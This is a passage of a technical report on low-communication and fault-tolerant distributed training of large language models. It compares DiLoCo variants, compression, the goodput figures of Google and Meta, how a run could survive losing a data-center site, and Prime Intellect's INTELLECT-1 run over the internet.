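Synchronizing DiLoCo's learners every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 increased perplexity by only 2.9%. Increasing the number of learners from 8 to 64 took eight times as much computation but reduced perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96.

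### Average and peak bandwidth

At 16 bits per number, the gradient of a model with 100 billion weights is 1,600 gigabits. If each training step takes 5 seconds, sending the gradient at every step requires 320 gigabits per second. With DiLoCo and H = 100, the same amount of data crosses the link every 500 seconds, an average of 3.2 gigabits per second.

A link of 3.2 gigabits per second would still be a poor choice. The outer gradient isn't ready until the hundredth inner step ends, and in the original method the learners then wait for the exchange to finish. On that link the exchange would take another 500 seconds, so the chips would be idle half the time. To finish it in 5 seconds, the owner would still need 320 gigabits per second, and the link would sit unused 99% of the time. DiLoCo alone lowers the average bandwidth needed but not the peak. INTELLECT-1 had this problem. According to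 Epoch AI, its machines trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes synchronizing.

In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) lowered peak traffic by splitting the model into fragments of a few layers each and synchronizing them in turn. With H = 100 and two fragments, for example, the learners merge one fragment at steps 100, 200 and 300, and the other at steps 150, 250 and 350. Each fragment still gets 100 inner steps between merges, and the total traffic is unchanged, but each exchange is smaller, so a slower link can complete it in the same time. In a 24-layer model with three layers per fragment, the peak falls to an eighth. The other layers keep training during each exchange. When the researchers froze them instead, the loss rose by 20%.

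Streaming DiLoCo also lets the learners keep training while a fragment is in transit. By the time the merged fragment arrives, each learner has changed its local copy, so the learner mixes the two versions, usually half and half. If the merged value of a weight is 0.90 and the local value is now 0.92, the learner continues from 0.91. A delay of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%, though the researchers advise no more than five. Training also suffered little when the two learners in these tests received an update a few steps apart, which would help an owner whose sites have different generations of chips.

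The other change is to send each number in the outer gradient in 4 bits, enough for a sign and a rough power of two. The learners add up the received values at 32 bits so that rounding errors don't accumulate. The researchers found no loss of quality from this.

The table applies these changes to the 100-billion-weight model. It assumes 108 layers in fragments of three.

| Method | Data per exchange | Time between exchanges | Average bandwidth | Bandwidth to finish within one step |
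|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous, 16 bits | 1,600 gigabits | 5 s | 320 gigabits/s | 320 gigabits/s |
| DiLoCo, H = 100, 16 bits | 1,600 gigabits | 500 s | 3.2 gigabits/s | 320 gigabits/s |
| DiLoCo, H = 100, 4 bits | 400 gigabits | 500 s | 0.8 gigabits/s | 80 gigabits/s |
| Streaming DiLoCo, H = 100, 4 bits | 11 gigabits | 14 s | 0.8 gigabits/s | 2.2 gigabits/s |

The average falls by a factor of 400, because the longer interval reduces it by a factor of 100 and the lower precision by a factor of 4. These figures count traffic in one direction, and each site receives about as much as it sends. They agree fairly well with a simulation in the Streaming DiLoCo paper. In that simulation, a model of this size needed 1 to 5 gigabits per second to keep its chips busy 95% of the time, compared with about 300 for synchronous training.

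Douillard and colleagues compared Streaming DiLoCo with synchronous training in real training runs of a 1-billion-weight model. After 250 billion tokens, both had a loss of 2.45, but Streaming DiLoCo had exchanged 11 terabytes, compared with 4,418 for synchronous training. The runs had only two learners, which is the easiest case, so the result is relevant to an owner with two sites but provides little evidence about a plan for 23.

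If Epoch AI's design for 23 sites used DiLoCo, sending 72 trillion values at 4 bits each, once every 100 steps of 4.8 seconds, would take an average of 0.6 terabits per second instead of links of 6 petabits per second. DiLoCo could also make batches of 63 million tokens workable, which extra bandwidth alone could not. With those batches and H = 100, the sites would exchange data every 27 seconds, so the signal delay of 24 milliseconds would hardly matter.

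Nobody has tried DiLoCo on a model close to that size. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes using a related method to train a model with 72 billion weights, a thousandth of that size. DiLoCo would probably appeal to a rich owner mainly because leasing existing capacity is faster than laying new cables.

### Sending fewer numbers

Quantization shrinks an update by storing each number in fewer bits. Another method, sparsification, sends only some of the numbers and treats the rest as zero. The usual form, top-k sparsification, sends a fixed percentage of the numbers, choosing those furthest from zero.

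Both methods lose information, and error feedback recovers some of it. Each learner stores whatever it didn't send and adds it to the next update. Suppose a model has two weights, their outer gradients are 0.5 and 0.3 in every round, and the learner can send only one number. In the first round it sends 0.5 and stores 0.3 for the other weight. In the next round the totals are 0.5 and 0.6, so it sends 0.6 and stores 0.5. Without error feedback, the learner would send the first weight's value every time, and the second would never reach the other learners.

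Douillard and colleagues tried top-k sparsification in the Streaming DiLoCo experiments and found it clearly worse than 4-bit values. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, suggest a reason. Only the largest values get through, and the outer momentum then keeps repeating them, so they dominate later updates. Their method, SparseLoCo, removes the outer momentum and lets error feedback do its job:

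eᵢ ← βeᵢ + Δᵢ

sᵢ = Q(top-k(eᵢ))

eᵢ ← eᵢ − sᵢ

θ ← θ − α × (average of all sᵢ)

Learner i adds its outer gradient to eᵢ, its store of unsent changes. It quantizes the largest values in the store (Q), sends the result, sᵢ, and then subtracts sᵢ from eᵢ. Like momentum, the store accumulates changes over many rounds, but each learner keeps its own store and sends only the largest values.

Sarfi and colleagues trained a 512-million-weight model with eight learners and H = 15. DiLoCo with 8-bit values sent 512 megabytes per exchange and reached a loss of 2.76. SparseLoCo sent about 3% of the values at 2 bits each, in a 17-megabyte message, and reached 2.70, almost the same as synchronous training at 2.69. Each value sent took 8.6 bits on average, 2 for the value itself and the rest to record which value it was.

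The gain in quality was smaller in their largest test, with 2 billion weights, 16 learners and H = 50. Synchronous training reached 2.34, SparseLoCo 2.36 and DiLoCo 2.37, so SparseLoCo's advantage there was mainly that it sent less data. Sarfi and colleagues also found that SparseLoCo has to send a larger share of the values when H is larger.

### When there are more learners

DiLoCo performs worse as the number of learners grows, partly because the learners' outer gradients point in different directions and cancel when averaged. In *MuLoCo*, Thérien, Huang and colleagues (2025) reduced this effect by replacing the inner optimizer, AdamW, with Muon, which rescales each update to a weight matrix so that a few directions don't dominate it. They found that learners using Muon produced better-aligned outer gradients.

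Thérien and colleagues tuned both methods on models of up to 3.1 billion weights, and MuLoCo had a lower loss than DiLoCo at every size. Muon is also better than AdamW in ordinary training, so they compared each method with synchronous training under the same optimizer. Relative to these baselines, MuLoCo still did better than DiLoCo when there were more than two learners. At 15 billion weights, MuLoCo did nearly as well with 16 learners as with one.

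MuLoCo can also use larger batches, which helps an owner keep millions of chips busy. For a model with 3.1 billion weights, MuLoCo's critical batch size was two to four times DiLoCo's.

A related method, IsoLoCo, applies a similar rescaling to the outer gradients before adding momentum. The order seems to matter, as *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) reports that replacing IsoLoCo's outer step with a rough version of Muon raised the loss by 3.4%.

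Additional learners also reduce the savings from sparsification. Learners can add dense gradients together as they pass them around a ring, so the messages stay the same size. Sparse messages contain different positions, and Thérien and colleagues note that each learner normally has to collect every learner's message. With the message sizes from Sarfi and colleagues' test, SparseLoCo would send about 30 times less data than 8-bit DiLoCo between two learners, but more than half as much among 32.

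Gossip methods don't require all learners to merge at once. In Kolehmainen, Blagoev and colleagues' *NoLoCo* (2025), each learner averages with one randomly chosen partner after every 50 inner steps. The model copies never become identical, so the method adds a term that pulls each one toward its partner. The remaining differences shrank as the inner learning rate fell toward the end of training. For a 6.8-billion-weight model with 16 copies, perplexity on one dataset was 15.7 with synchronous training, 16.6 with NoLoCo and 17.3 with DiLoCo.

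*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) splits the outer step into two kinds of mixing. The learners average their weights in the background while they run the next H inner steps. At the end of those steps, they can also exchange their newest outer gradients in pairs, but they have to wait for that exchange. Each learner then applies its outer gradient to the averaged weights. Every learner starts from its own latest weights, which differ slightly from the others', whereas Streaming DiLoCo merges slightly outdated values.

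With eight learners, H = 100 and a model of 1.5 billion weights, DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 18.65. In a simulation of links at 200 megabits per second, its chips were busy 53% of the time. Background averaging alone raised this to 100% but worsened perplexity to 19.42. Adding the pairwise exchange improved perplexity to 18.80 but reduced the time the chips were busy to 66%.

Gossip is mostly useful on slow, unreliable networks, where one failed connection can force an all-reduce to start again. An owner with a handful of sites and dedicated fiber gains less, since Streaming DiLoCo already hides most of the waiting. (Decoupled DiLoCo, a later variant, deals more directly with the loss of a learner.)

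### Choosing the settings

An owner who uses DiLoCo has to choose four things that synchronous training between sites either doesn't involve or makes much less delicate.

| Choice | Range in these experiments | How it goes wrong | What the loss curve looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronization interval (H) | 15 to 2,000 | Too long: learners drift apart and outer steps are few. Too short: the link becomes a bottleneck | Too long: smooth, but above the synchronous curve. Too short: normal per step, slow per day |
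| Number of learners | 1 to 64 | Outer gradients cancel, and each learner may get a smaller batch | Smooth, with a gap that widens as learners are added |
| Precision and sparsity | 1 to 32 bits; 0.05% to 100% of values | Too little information gets through | A small gap at first, then a much higher loss below some threshold |
| Outer learning rate and momentum | Mostly 0.4 to 0.8, and 0.3 to 0.9 | Too high: the outer step overshoots. Too low: much of the learners' progress is lost | Too high: jumps after outer steps. Too low: a slow decline |

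The safe value of H depends heavily on the run. The 2023 experiment lost little quality at H = 500, but Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues found that quality fell steeply as H increased. Their 1.5-billion-weight model reached a perplexity of 17.53 with synchronous training, 18.65 at H = 100, 22.67 at H = 500 and 28.17 at H = 1,000. One likely reason is that the run was short. Training on 10 billion tokens in batches of 524,288 takes about 19,000 steps, which allows only 19 outer steps at H = 1,000. The learners also split one batch between them, whereas each learner in the 2023 experiment had a full-sized batch. Planners therefore have reason to consider the number of outer steps as well as the number of inner ones.

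Sarfi and colleagues found that DiLoCo's loss increased with the number of learners. At H = 50 and with a fixed amount of training text, it rose from 2.81 with 8 learners to 2.87 with 16 and 2.93 with 32, while synchronous training stayed at 2.69. Epoch AI estimates that going from one learner to eight does as much harm as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. Owners can partly avoid this harm by using one learner per site instead of several.

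Compression seems to do little harm up to a point, after which the loss rises sharply. In Sarfi and colleagues' tests of SparseLoCo, using 32, 3 or 2 bits per value gave a loss of 2.70, but using 1 bit gave 4.79, a loss so high that the model had learned very little. Sending too few or too many values can also raise the loss. With 32 learners, sending 0.78% of the values gave a loss of 3.09, sending 6.25% gave 2.88, and sending 25% gave 3.02. When a learner sends too much, little remains in its store of unsent changes, and the method loses the benefit of momentum.

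The outer settings are probably the hardest to copy from someone else's run, because a setting that speeds up one run could plausibly make another overshoot. In the 2023 experiment, a learning rate of 0.7 with momentum of 0.9 worked reliably, while plain gradient descent and Adam did poorly as outer optimizers. But Kolehmainen and colleagues found that momentum of 0.3 suited DiLoCo better in their tests. By the formula above, the higher momentum can amplify a persistent change seven times, while the lower one leaves it at its original size.

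A spike in the loss isn't always a bad sign. In the 2023 experiment, perplexity jumped when DiLoCo took over from normal training, because the researchers had restarted the inner learning rate with a warm-up, but it soon recovered. When they randomly dropped half of the learners' outer gradients, perplexity spiked temporarily but ended only 2.1% worse.

Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues suggest a warning signal for their gossip methods based on the learners' predictions rather than their weights. They ran each learner's copy of the model on the same text and measured how much its predictions differed from those of the averaged model. Jumps in this measure usually coincided with loss spikes, while the distance between the copies' weights was a poor guide to how well training was going. The predictions differed most just after an outer step and grew closer during the inner steps, which points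 to the outer step as the main source of instability.

### A failure that the loss curve understated

A low-communication run can have a smooth loss curve and still produce a much worse model. Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, using nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's small open-source program for every stage of making a chatbot. They trained a model with about 550 million weights, using eight learners, H = 100, an outer learning rate of 0.8 and momentum of 0.9. The loss fell steadily throughout pretraining but stayed 0.15 to 0.20 above the synchronous run's.

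The damage became obvious when Acker and colleagues trained both models on conversations and example answers. On MMLU, a test with four choices per question, the synchronous model then scored 33% and the DiLoCo model 24.7%, no better than guessing. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the synchronous model scored 43.6% and the DiLoCo model 24%. They also tried switching the DiLoCo model to synchronous training after pretraining, but it still scored only 24.5% on MMLU.

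Acker and colleagues suggest that the learners' internal representations had drifted apart in a way averaging couldn't fix, but they didn't test this explanation. Poor settings could also have caused the gap. A gap of 0.15 to 0.20 is unusually large. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues' perplexities, also with eight learners and H = 100, correspond to a gap of about 0.06. Acker and colleagues took their outer settings from research on DiLoCo with AdamW, but nanochat uses Muon for some of its weights. The example settings on the MuLoCo project page by Therien, Huang and colleagues (2025) use a lower momentum of 0.6.

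Acker and colleagues call the damage irreversible, which their experiment doesn't establish because they tried to repair the model only in the short final stages. More synchronous pretraining might have worked. Their synchronous model was also so small that it scored only eight points above guessing on MMLU, so a modest setback could erase that margin. Streaming DiLoCo's 1-billion-weight model, trained with two learners, did about as well as its synchronous counterpart on three benchmarks, but both were tested straight after pretraining. Before committing a frontier run to DiLoCo, an owner can check for this failure with fairly little compute by training a small model both ways, fine-tuning both versions, and comparing the finished models.

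## Keeping a run going when a site is lost

In the original DiLoCo, all the learners wait for one another at each outer step to exchange updates. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues point out that one broken connection can abort this exchange, and that skipping it risks instability because only the exchange synchronizes the learners' copies of the model. A run spread over several sites can therefore stop when any one of them fails. To avoid this, the software has to detect the loss, continue without the missing chips and add them back later.

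### Why one failure stops every chip

Synchronous training needs every chip's gradient at every step, so one failed chip leaves all the others waiting. The usual remedy is to stop the job, replace the faulty machine, reconnect every chip and reload the last checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the weights and optimizer state. The chips then repeat any steps completed since that checkpoint.

Larger clusters fail more often and take longer to restart. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report that a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs spent 95% to 97% of its time training. At 100,000 GPUs, they expect a failure every 18 minutes and a restart of up to 10 minutes, which leaves as little as 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44%, for training. Reconnecting 16,000 GPUs takes 17 seconds, but reconnecting 98,000 takes about 200 seconds.

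Goodput is the share of a cluster's allotted time that goes into useful training steps. Google raises it with elastic resizing. Its scheduler hands out chips in groups called slices, and when a chip fails, the system drops the slice containing it, regroups the rest and continues with a smaller batch. According to Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), each interruption delays training by tens of seconds instead of ten minutes or more, and training runs at about 97% of full speed until the slice returns. Google's earlier report, *Gemini* (2023), describes a simpler method for the first Gemini models, in which the system kept spare copies of the model in memory and restarted from an intact one.

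*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports a goodput of 93% for Gemini 2.5 and 97% for the smaller Gemini 1.0 run. About half of Gemini 2.5's lost time was spent on resizing, and the other half on rare cases in which resizing failed. The 93% would fall to about 89% if it excluded the steps that were repeats or rollbacks for debugging, which made up around 4.5% of the total.

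Salpekar and colleagues at Meta tested a similar method on a larger scale, with 12 copies of the model running on 98,000 GPUs across four nearby buildings. When they shut down one copy, the other 11 continued training. When the missing copy came back, it fetched the current weights from a healthy one and contributed a gradient of zero to that step, after which its weights matched the others'.

They estimate that this raises useful time from 44% to 80%, assuming each failure stops training for three minutes. In the test, dropping the copy took about three minutes and adding it back took another 100 seconds. The estimate apparently relies on two fixes that Meta hadn't yet tried at full scale, and without them the same calculation gives about 72%. Even so, an owner with fast links between sites can survive the loss of a copy without giving up synchronous training.

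### How Decoupled DiLoCo works

Elastic resizing still pauses every chip at each failure. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo limits the pause to one learner (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*). During normal training, each learner exchanges data only with a central program, the synchronizer, which holds the reference copy of the weights and carries out the outer step.

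As in Streaming DiLoCo, the software splits the model into fragments, here 24 of them. It merges one fragment per step, so each fragment's turn comes around every 24 steps. A merge works like this:

1. Each learner trains on its own share of the text. After every step it reports how many steps and tokens it has processed since the last update to each fragment.
2. The synchronizer waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum, have reported. In most of the experiments the quorum was one.
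3. It then waits a little longer, for a period called the grace window, so that slower learners can take part.
4. It copies the fragment from every learner that reported and combines their outer gradients, with more weight for learners that processed more text.
5. It applies the outer step and sends out the new fragment. Each learner overwrites its own version and has kept training throughout.

A learner that doesn't report gets a weight of zero, and the merge goes ahead without it.

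The grace window uses time that would otherwise go to waste. The system allows two training steps for each merge, so the slack is:

slack = 2 × step time − time to reach the quorum − time to synchronize

If steps last 5 seconds, the quorum takes 2 seconds, and synchronizing takes 4, then there are 4 seconds to spare. The synchronizer waits for part of that time and keeps the rest as a safety margin.

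This short wait matters a great deal. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a 2-billion-weight model on eight learners with two types of TPU. (The types are v5e and v5p in the paper's text, but v6e and v5p in its table and in Google's announcement.) The slowest learners were 18% behind the fastest, and the researchers added another 10% of variation. The scores are averages over seven text tests and seven image tests.

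| Quorum | Grace window | Goodput | Text score | Image score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight learners | Off | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| One learner | Off | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| One learner | On | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Without the grace window, the synchronizer usually merged one learner at a time, and the model was much worse even though no chip was ever idle. High goodput alone is therefore weak evidence that a run is going well.

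An older asynchronous method had a similar weakness. *GeoMesh* (2026) compared it with ordinary DiLoCo on a 150-million-weight model. The older method finished its training text in 7 hours, compared with 12 for DiLoCo, but took longer to reach the target quality. The method's original description doesn't specify a grace period, so *GeoMesh* had to choose one, and a better choice might have improved the result.

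The synchronizer weights each learner by this formula:

weight = tokens × (tokens / steps)

Suppose a healthy learner has taken 24 steps of 1 million tokens since the last merge. Counting tokens in millions, its weight is 24 × 1 = 24. A slow learner that took only 12 such steps has a weight of 12 × 1 = 12. A learner that lost half its chips and took 24 steps of half a million tokens has also processed 12 million tokens, but its weight is only 12 × 0.5 = 6 because smaller batches give noisier updates.

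If the synchronizer simply averaged the learners' outer gradients, losing a learner would also change the size of the outer step. The gradients point in almost unrelated directions, so their average gets shorter as learners are added. Going from two learners to one would make it about 40% longer. Douillard, Rush and colleagues avoid this for most of the model by averaging the gradients' lengths and directions separately, so the step stays about the same size however many learners contribute. With 16 learners, this raised the average image score from 28.2 to 33.6.

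### How a learner comes back

After a short interruption, a learner resumes from its slightly outdated weights, and the normal cycle of merges replaces them fragment by fragment. After a long one, it has to start from another learner's state:

1. The returning learner connects to the synchronizer and waits for the next merged fragment, which carries a time stamp.
2. It sends that time stamp to a healthy learner and asks for a copy of its weights and optimizer state.
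3. The healthy learner keeps training, and sends the copy once it has received the same update itself.
4. The returning learner stores all the updates that arrive during the transfer, applies them afterward, and rejoins.

The whole procedure must finish within 24 steps, so a returning learner is never further out of date than any other learner is allowed to be. If the transfer takes longer, the other learners wait.

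Meeting that limit takes a faster link than normal training does. The copy contains three numbers per weight, while the routine exchange sends one twenty-fourth of the weights at each step. For a model of Llama 3's size with six-second steps and 16 bits per number, the routine exchange needs about 45 gigabits per second (11 with 4-bit compression). Bringing a learner back without a pause needs another 135 gigabits per second. On a 5-gigabit link, the copy alone would take over an hour. An owner who leases just enough capacity for normal training may have to pause the run or leave the recovered site out of it.

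Very old updates can be harmful. Shah and Sun (2026), in *Cosine-Gated Adam-Decay*, delayed the updates in a small DiLoCo system that used the standard outer step. When the updates to a 1-billion-weight model arrived eight rounds late, its loss rose to 241, compared with about 10.8 for random guessing. This is weak evidence against Decoupled DiLoCo, because the models had barely trained (their loss was still 7.5 with no delay) and real delays should be much shorter. But the result does support discarding the work of a site that has been cut off for a long time.

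### Up to 2.4 million simulated chips

Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated clusters of 150,000 to 2.4 million chips. Each chip failed at random, on average once a year, so a cluster of 1.2 million chips averaged one failure every 26 seconds. Each failure removed the chip's slice, which came back after a random delay, and each resizing took tens of seconds.

The simulator logged these events. Real training runs on roughly a thousand chips then replayed the log, shrinking their batches and dropping learners at the logged times. The goodput figures below come only from the simulation.

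| Simulated chips | 1 learner, without elastic resizing | 1 learner, with elastic resizing | 2 learners | 4 learners | 8 learners | 16 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 94% | 96% | 98% | 99% |
| 300,000 | 57% | 80% | 88% | 93% | 96% | 98% |
| 600,000 | 38% | 69% | 80% | 89% | 94% | 96% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 70% | 82% | 88% | 93% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 54% | 73% | 80% | 86% |

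A single learner is the same as ordinary data-parallel training. At 1.2 million chips, eight learners achieve 88% and elastic data-parallel training achieves 58%, so the eight learners complete about 1.5 times as much useful training per day. Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), instead compares the 88% with 27%, the figure without elastic resizing. Google was already using elastic resizing for Gemini 2.5.

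The researchers' rule of thumb is that M learners have the same goodput as one learner with 1/M as many chips. Each learner is in effect a separate elastic run that stops only for its own failures. For example, eight learners sharing 1.2 million chips have 150,000 each, and the table lists 88% goodput both for them and for a single elastic learner with 150,000 chips. Of the ten such comparisons the table allows, eight agree to within 2 percentage points, and the other two, both at 2.4 million chips, differ by 4 points.

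The researchers acknowledge that their assumed failure rate is pessimistic. Meta's estimate of a failure every 18 minutes among 100,000 GPUs is equivalent to one interruption per GPU every 3.4 years. At that rate, a cluster of 1.2 million would fail about as often as one of 350,000 in the simulation. The row for 300,000 chips is therefore a closer guide to a cluster of that size, and it shows eight learners beating elastic training by 16 points instead of 30.

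The claim of "strictly zero global downtime" in the paper's abstract refers to uptime, a more lenient measure that counts the system as running if any learner is making progress. With eight learners, uptime was 100% up to 1.2 million chips and 99% at 2.4 million. With only two learners, it was 90% and 80%.

### The quality of the finished models

High goodput is of little use if the resulting model is worse. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained versions of Gemma, Google's family of open models, both ways and compared their average scores on text and image tests. Decoupled DiLoCo used eight learners throughout.

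| Model | Training tokens | Simulated failures | Data-parallel (text / image) | Decoupled DiLoCo (text / image) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion weights | 26 billion | None | 55.1 / 38.2 | 54.4 / 37.6 |
| 2 billion | 1.3 trillion | None | 64.5 / 50.6 | 64.9 / 52.1 |
| 5 billion | 72 billion | None | 62.5 / 49.3 | 62.8 / 47.2 |
| 5 billion | 1 trillion | None | 70.1 / 58.7 | 69.8 / 58.8 |
| 5 billion | 1 trillion | 1.2 million chips | 69.7 / 59.4 | 69.8 / 58.6 |
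| 9 billion | 141 billion | None | 67.8 / 56.2 | 68.0 / 55.3 |
| Mixture of experts, 2.8 billion active | 170 billion | None | 68.4 / 54.9 | 67.9 / 55.1 |
| Mixture of experts, 2.8 billion active | 170 billion | 1.2 million chips | Not reported | 68.4 / 54.3 |

Most of these differences are probably noise. On one image test, the data-parallel 5-billion-weight model scored from 32.4 to 36.2, depending on the simulated failure rate. But there is a pattern in the short runs of dense models (those that use every weight for each token), where Decoupled DiLoCo had a lower image average at all three sizes and its 5-billion-weight model was behind on all seven image tests. That gap disappeared in the runs with a trillion tokens or more and no failures. This is encouraging for a frontier project because those runs used 200 or more tokens per weight, compared with about 15 in the short dense runs and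 500 per active weight in Epoch AI's design.

The mixture-of-experts result is a little surprising. Training such a model includes a correction that spreads tokens evenly among the experts. Each learner can apply this correction only to its own text, but that doesn't seem to have done any harm.

The 5-billion-weight models also avoided the collapse that Acker and colleagues saw in their small DiLoCo model after fine-tuning. Google gave the same further training to three of them, one built with data-parallel training and two with Decoupled DiLoCo, with and without failures. The Decoupled DiLoCo models performed about as well as the data-parallel model on coding and multilingual questions. They did much better on school mathematics, scoring 35.4% without failures and 28.7% with them, against 23.8% for the data-parallel model. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test of knowledge, they scored 18.6% and 18.3%,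 against 21.4%. Such large differences in both directions suggest that the tests are noisy for models of this size. Still, both Decoupled DiLoCo models scored lower on knowledge, so the comparison is worth repeating at larger scale.

### Adding learners during a run

An owner who loses a site may want to replace it with chips from elsewhere. Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested adding learners for half of the total computation to a 2-billion-weight model that normally had four. Doubling the number of learners cut training time to 0.75 of the original, while ordinary data-parallel training took 1.02 times as long because it spent time resizing and sending gradients over slow links. With four times as many learners, the figures were 0.62 and 0.80. Quality didn't change noticeably.

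The times for Decoupled DiLoCo almost exactly match what you would calculate by assuming that adding a learner adds no overhead. That suggests the researchers calculated them instead of timing a real run, so an owner should expect somewhat worse performance.

### Four regions and 2 to 5 gigabits per second

In the most realistic test of distance, Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners in four parts of the United States: one in the Midwest, two in the South, three in the West and two on the Great Plains. Douillard gives the bandwidth between regions as 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centers can provide. Each step took about as long as when all the learners were in one data center, because the exchange between learners fitted inside a training step.

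Douillard also writes that the system was more than 20 times faster than conventional methods. The comparison is with data-parallel training over the same slow links. The paper calls this comparison "somewhat contrived" and notes that a large project would arrange enough bandwidth beforehand. The paper reports how fast the 12-billion-weight run was, but not how good the model was.

The announcement's other comparison, 0.84 gigabits per second for Decoupled DiLoCo against 198 for data-parallel training, comes from a separate simulation. According to the paper's appendix, it assumes a model with 5 billion weights, eight data centers, one-second steps, and enough bandwidth to keep the chips computing 95% of the time. It also assumes that Decoupled DiLoCo sends its updates at 4 bits per number. At 16 bits, Decoupled DiLoCo needs 3.3 gigabits per second, so the saving falls from about 236 times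 to 60. With five-second steps, the 4-bit version needs 0.17 gigabits per second and data-parallel training needs 40. The ratio is plausible for other runs, but the 0.84 figure applies only to a small model and would grow with the number of weights.

### Losing a site for good

None of these experiments included the permanent loss of a whole site. The simulated failures were random and independent, and the chips always came back online. A missile would destroy all the chips at a site at once, possibly along with cables or power lines that other sites use.

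The algorithm should handle the first few minutes, since it already gives an absent learner a weight of zero. After that, the run continues more slowly. If eight equal sites have 100 days of work left and one is lost, the other seven would take 114 days. With two equal sites, the remaining one would take 200. The slowdown depends on how many learners a single event can remove. In Google's four-region test, losing the West would have removed three of the eight learners and made the remaining work take 60% longer. The owner would also have to reassign the lost site's share of the training text.

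Two of the experiments resemble a lasting loss in some respects. In one, Google raised the number of learners from 4 to 16 and later cut it back to 4, and the final model was no worse. In the other, Salpekar and colleagues removed up to three copies at a time from small synchronous runs on 256 GPUs, for as long as 4,000 steps, and found no clear difference in the finished models. They recommend lowering the learning rate while copies are missing, in proportion to the square root of the share of copies still working. Both results suggest that the training method tolerates a big drop in capacity. Neither experiment tested whether the network and control software would survive an attack, or how a run would fare after attacks on several sites.

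### Where the synchronizer runs

Every learner depends on the synchronizer, which runs on ordinary processors rather than AI chips and is split into as many parts (shards) as there are learners. Douillard, Rush and colleagues expect these machines to fail rarely. In their design, a learner's shard keeps running when the learner fails, so the merge can continue. This assumption is reasonable when a chip breaks but not when a building is destroyed. The researchers don't say where the shards were in the four-region test, and they report no experiment in which the synchronizer failed.

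If all the shards are at one site, destroying that site stops the merging. The learners never wait for the synchronizer, so they would keep training separately and their models would drift apart. They also get the global step count from the synchronizer, so they would have no signal to finish. The run would depend on a few racks of ordinary servers, even though its many thousands of chips were dispersed.

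Placing each shard beside its learner isn't automatically safer, because the shards combine the outer gradients through an all-reduce. Losing one shard could block the merge for every learner unless the software can regroup without it.

Rebuilding the synchronizer looks feasible, however. The system regularly saves a coordinated checkpoint. The synchronizer saves its own state and sends a marker with its next messages, and each learner saves its state when the marker arrives. An owner who keeps these checkpoints at several sites can restart from any of them. Even without a checkpoint, each surviving learner has a nearly current copy of the model, so only the outer momentum is lost. A standby synchronizer needs little hardware. For a model of Llama 3's size, the weights and momentum at 32 bits take up about 3.2 terabytes, which fits in the memory of a few servers.

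The harder problem is deciding when a standby should take over. If someone cuts the cable between two sites, each may start its own synchronizer and train a separate model. The usual solution is a majority vote among at least three locations, one of which can be very small. Meta's system uses a consensus service to decide which copies of the model are healthy. An early version took 9 seconds per decision with 100,000 GPUs, and engineers reduced that to 0.7 seconds. The owner also has to check any other shared software, such as Pathways, the Google system that allocates chips to the learners and the synchronizer.

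Another option is to have no synchronizer. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) proposes a method in which each learner exchanges updates directly with a few others. A failure then delays only nearby learners, if the software can skip or reschedule the failed exchange. This removes the central point of failure, but the learners no longer share one reference copy of the model.

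## Training over the public internet

Since 2024, startups have trained several language models over the public internet, the largest with 72 billion weights. These projects face real failures because contributors can withdraw their machines at any moment, whereas Google simulated the failures in its tests of Decoupled DiLoCo. The startups' reports are the best record so far of low-communication training on bad networks and unreliable machines.

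### INTELLECT-1

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, between October 10 and November 22, 2024. The run covered 1 trillion tokens and took about 6 × 10²² operations. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong et al., 2024) lists 30 contributors, including companies such as Hugging Face and people who gave only an online handle. Every machine was a server with eight H100s, NVIDIA's main data center GPU at the time, rather than a gaming computer. The servers were in up to eight data centers in North America, Europe and Asia, and at most 14 servers (112 GPUs) worked at once.

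The run used DiLoCo with 100 inner steps per round (H = 100), which took about 38 minutes. The servers then rounded their outer gradients to 8 bits per number and summed them by passing them around a ring. Together, the infrequent synchronization and the rounding cut traffic by a factor of 400.

Bandwidth between servers ranged from 500 megabits to 4 gigabits per second, and a fast connection could suddenly slow down for no apparent reason. Because a ring of servers is only as fast as its slowest link, a background program kept measuring the connections and ordered the servers to make that link as fast as possible.

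| Location of the servers | Median exchange | Time not spent communicating | Share of the GPUs' peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without exchanges | None | 100% | 43.3% |
| United States | 103 seconds | 95.7% | 41.4% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 85.6% | 37.1% |
| Three continents | 469 seconds | 83.0% | 36.0% |

The longer exchanges were due to poor bandwidth between continents, which Jaghouar and colleagues partly blame on the private network software they used. Signal delay can't explain the extra time, since a signal crosses the Atlantic in a fraction of a second. An owner with dedicated fiber over the same distances would avoid most of that extra time.

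The 83% figure also leaves out other interruptions. At the reported speed per GPU, roughly 50 H100s working without a break would have finished the run in 42 days. The run peaked at 112 H100s, so it either used far fewer for much of the time or lost many hours to pauses and restarts.

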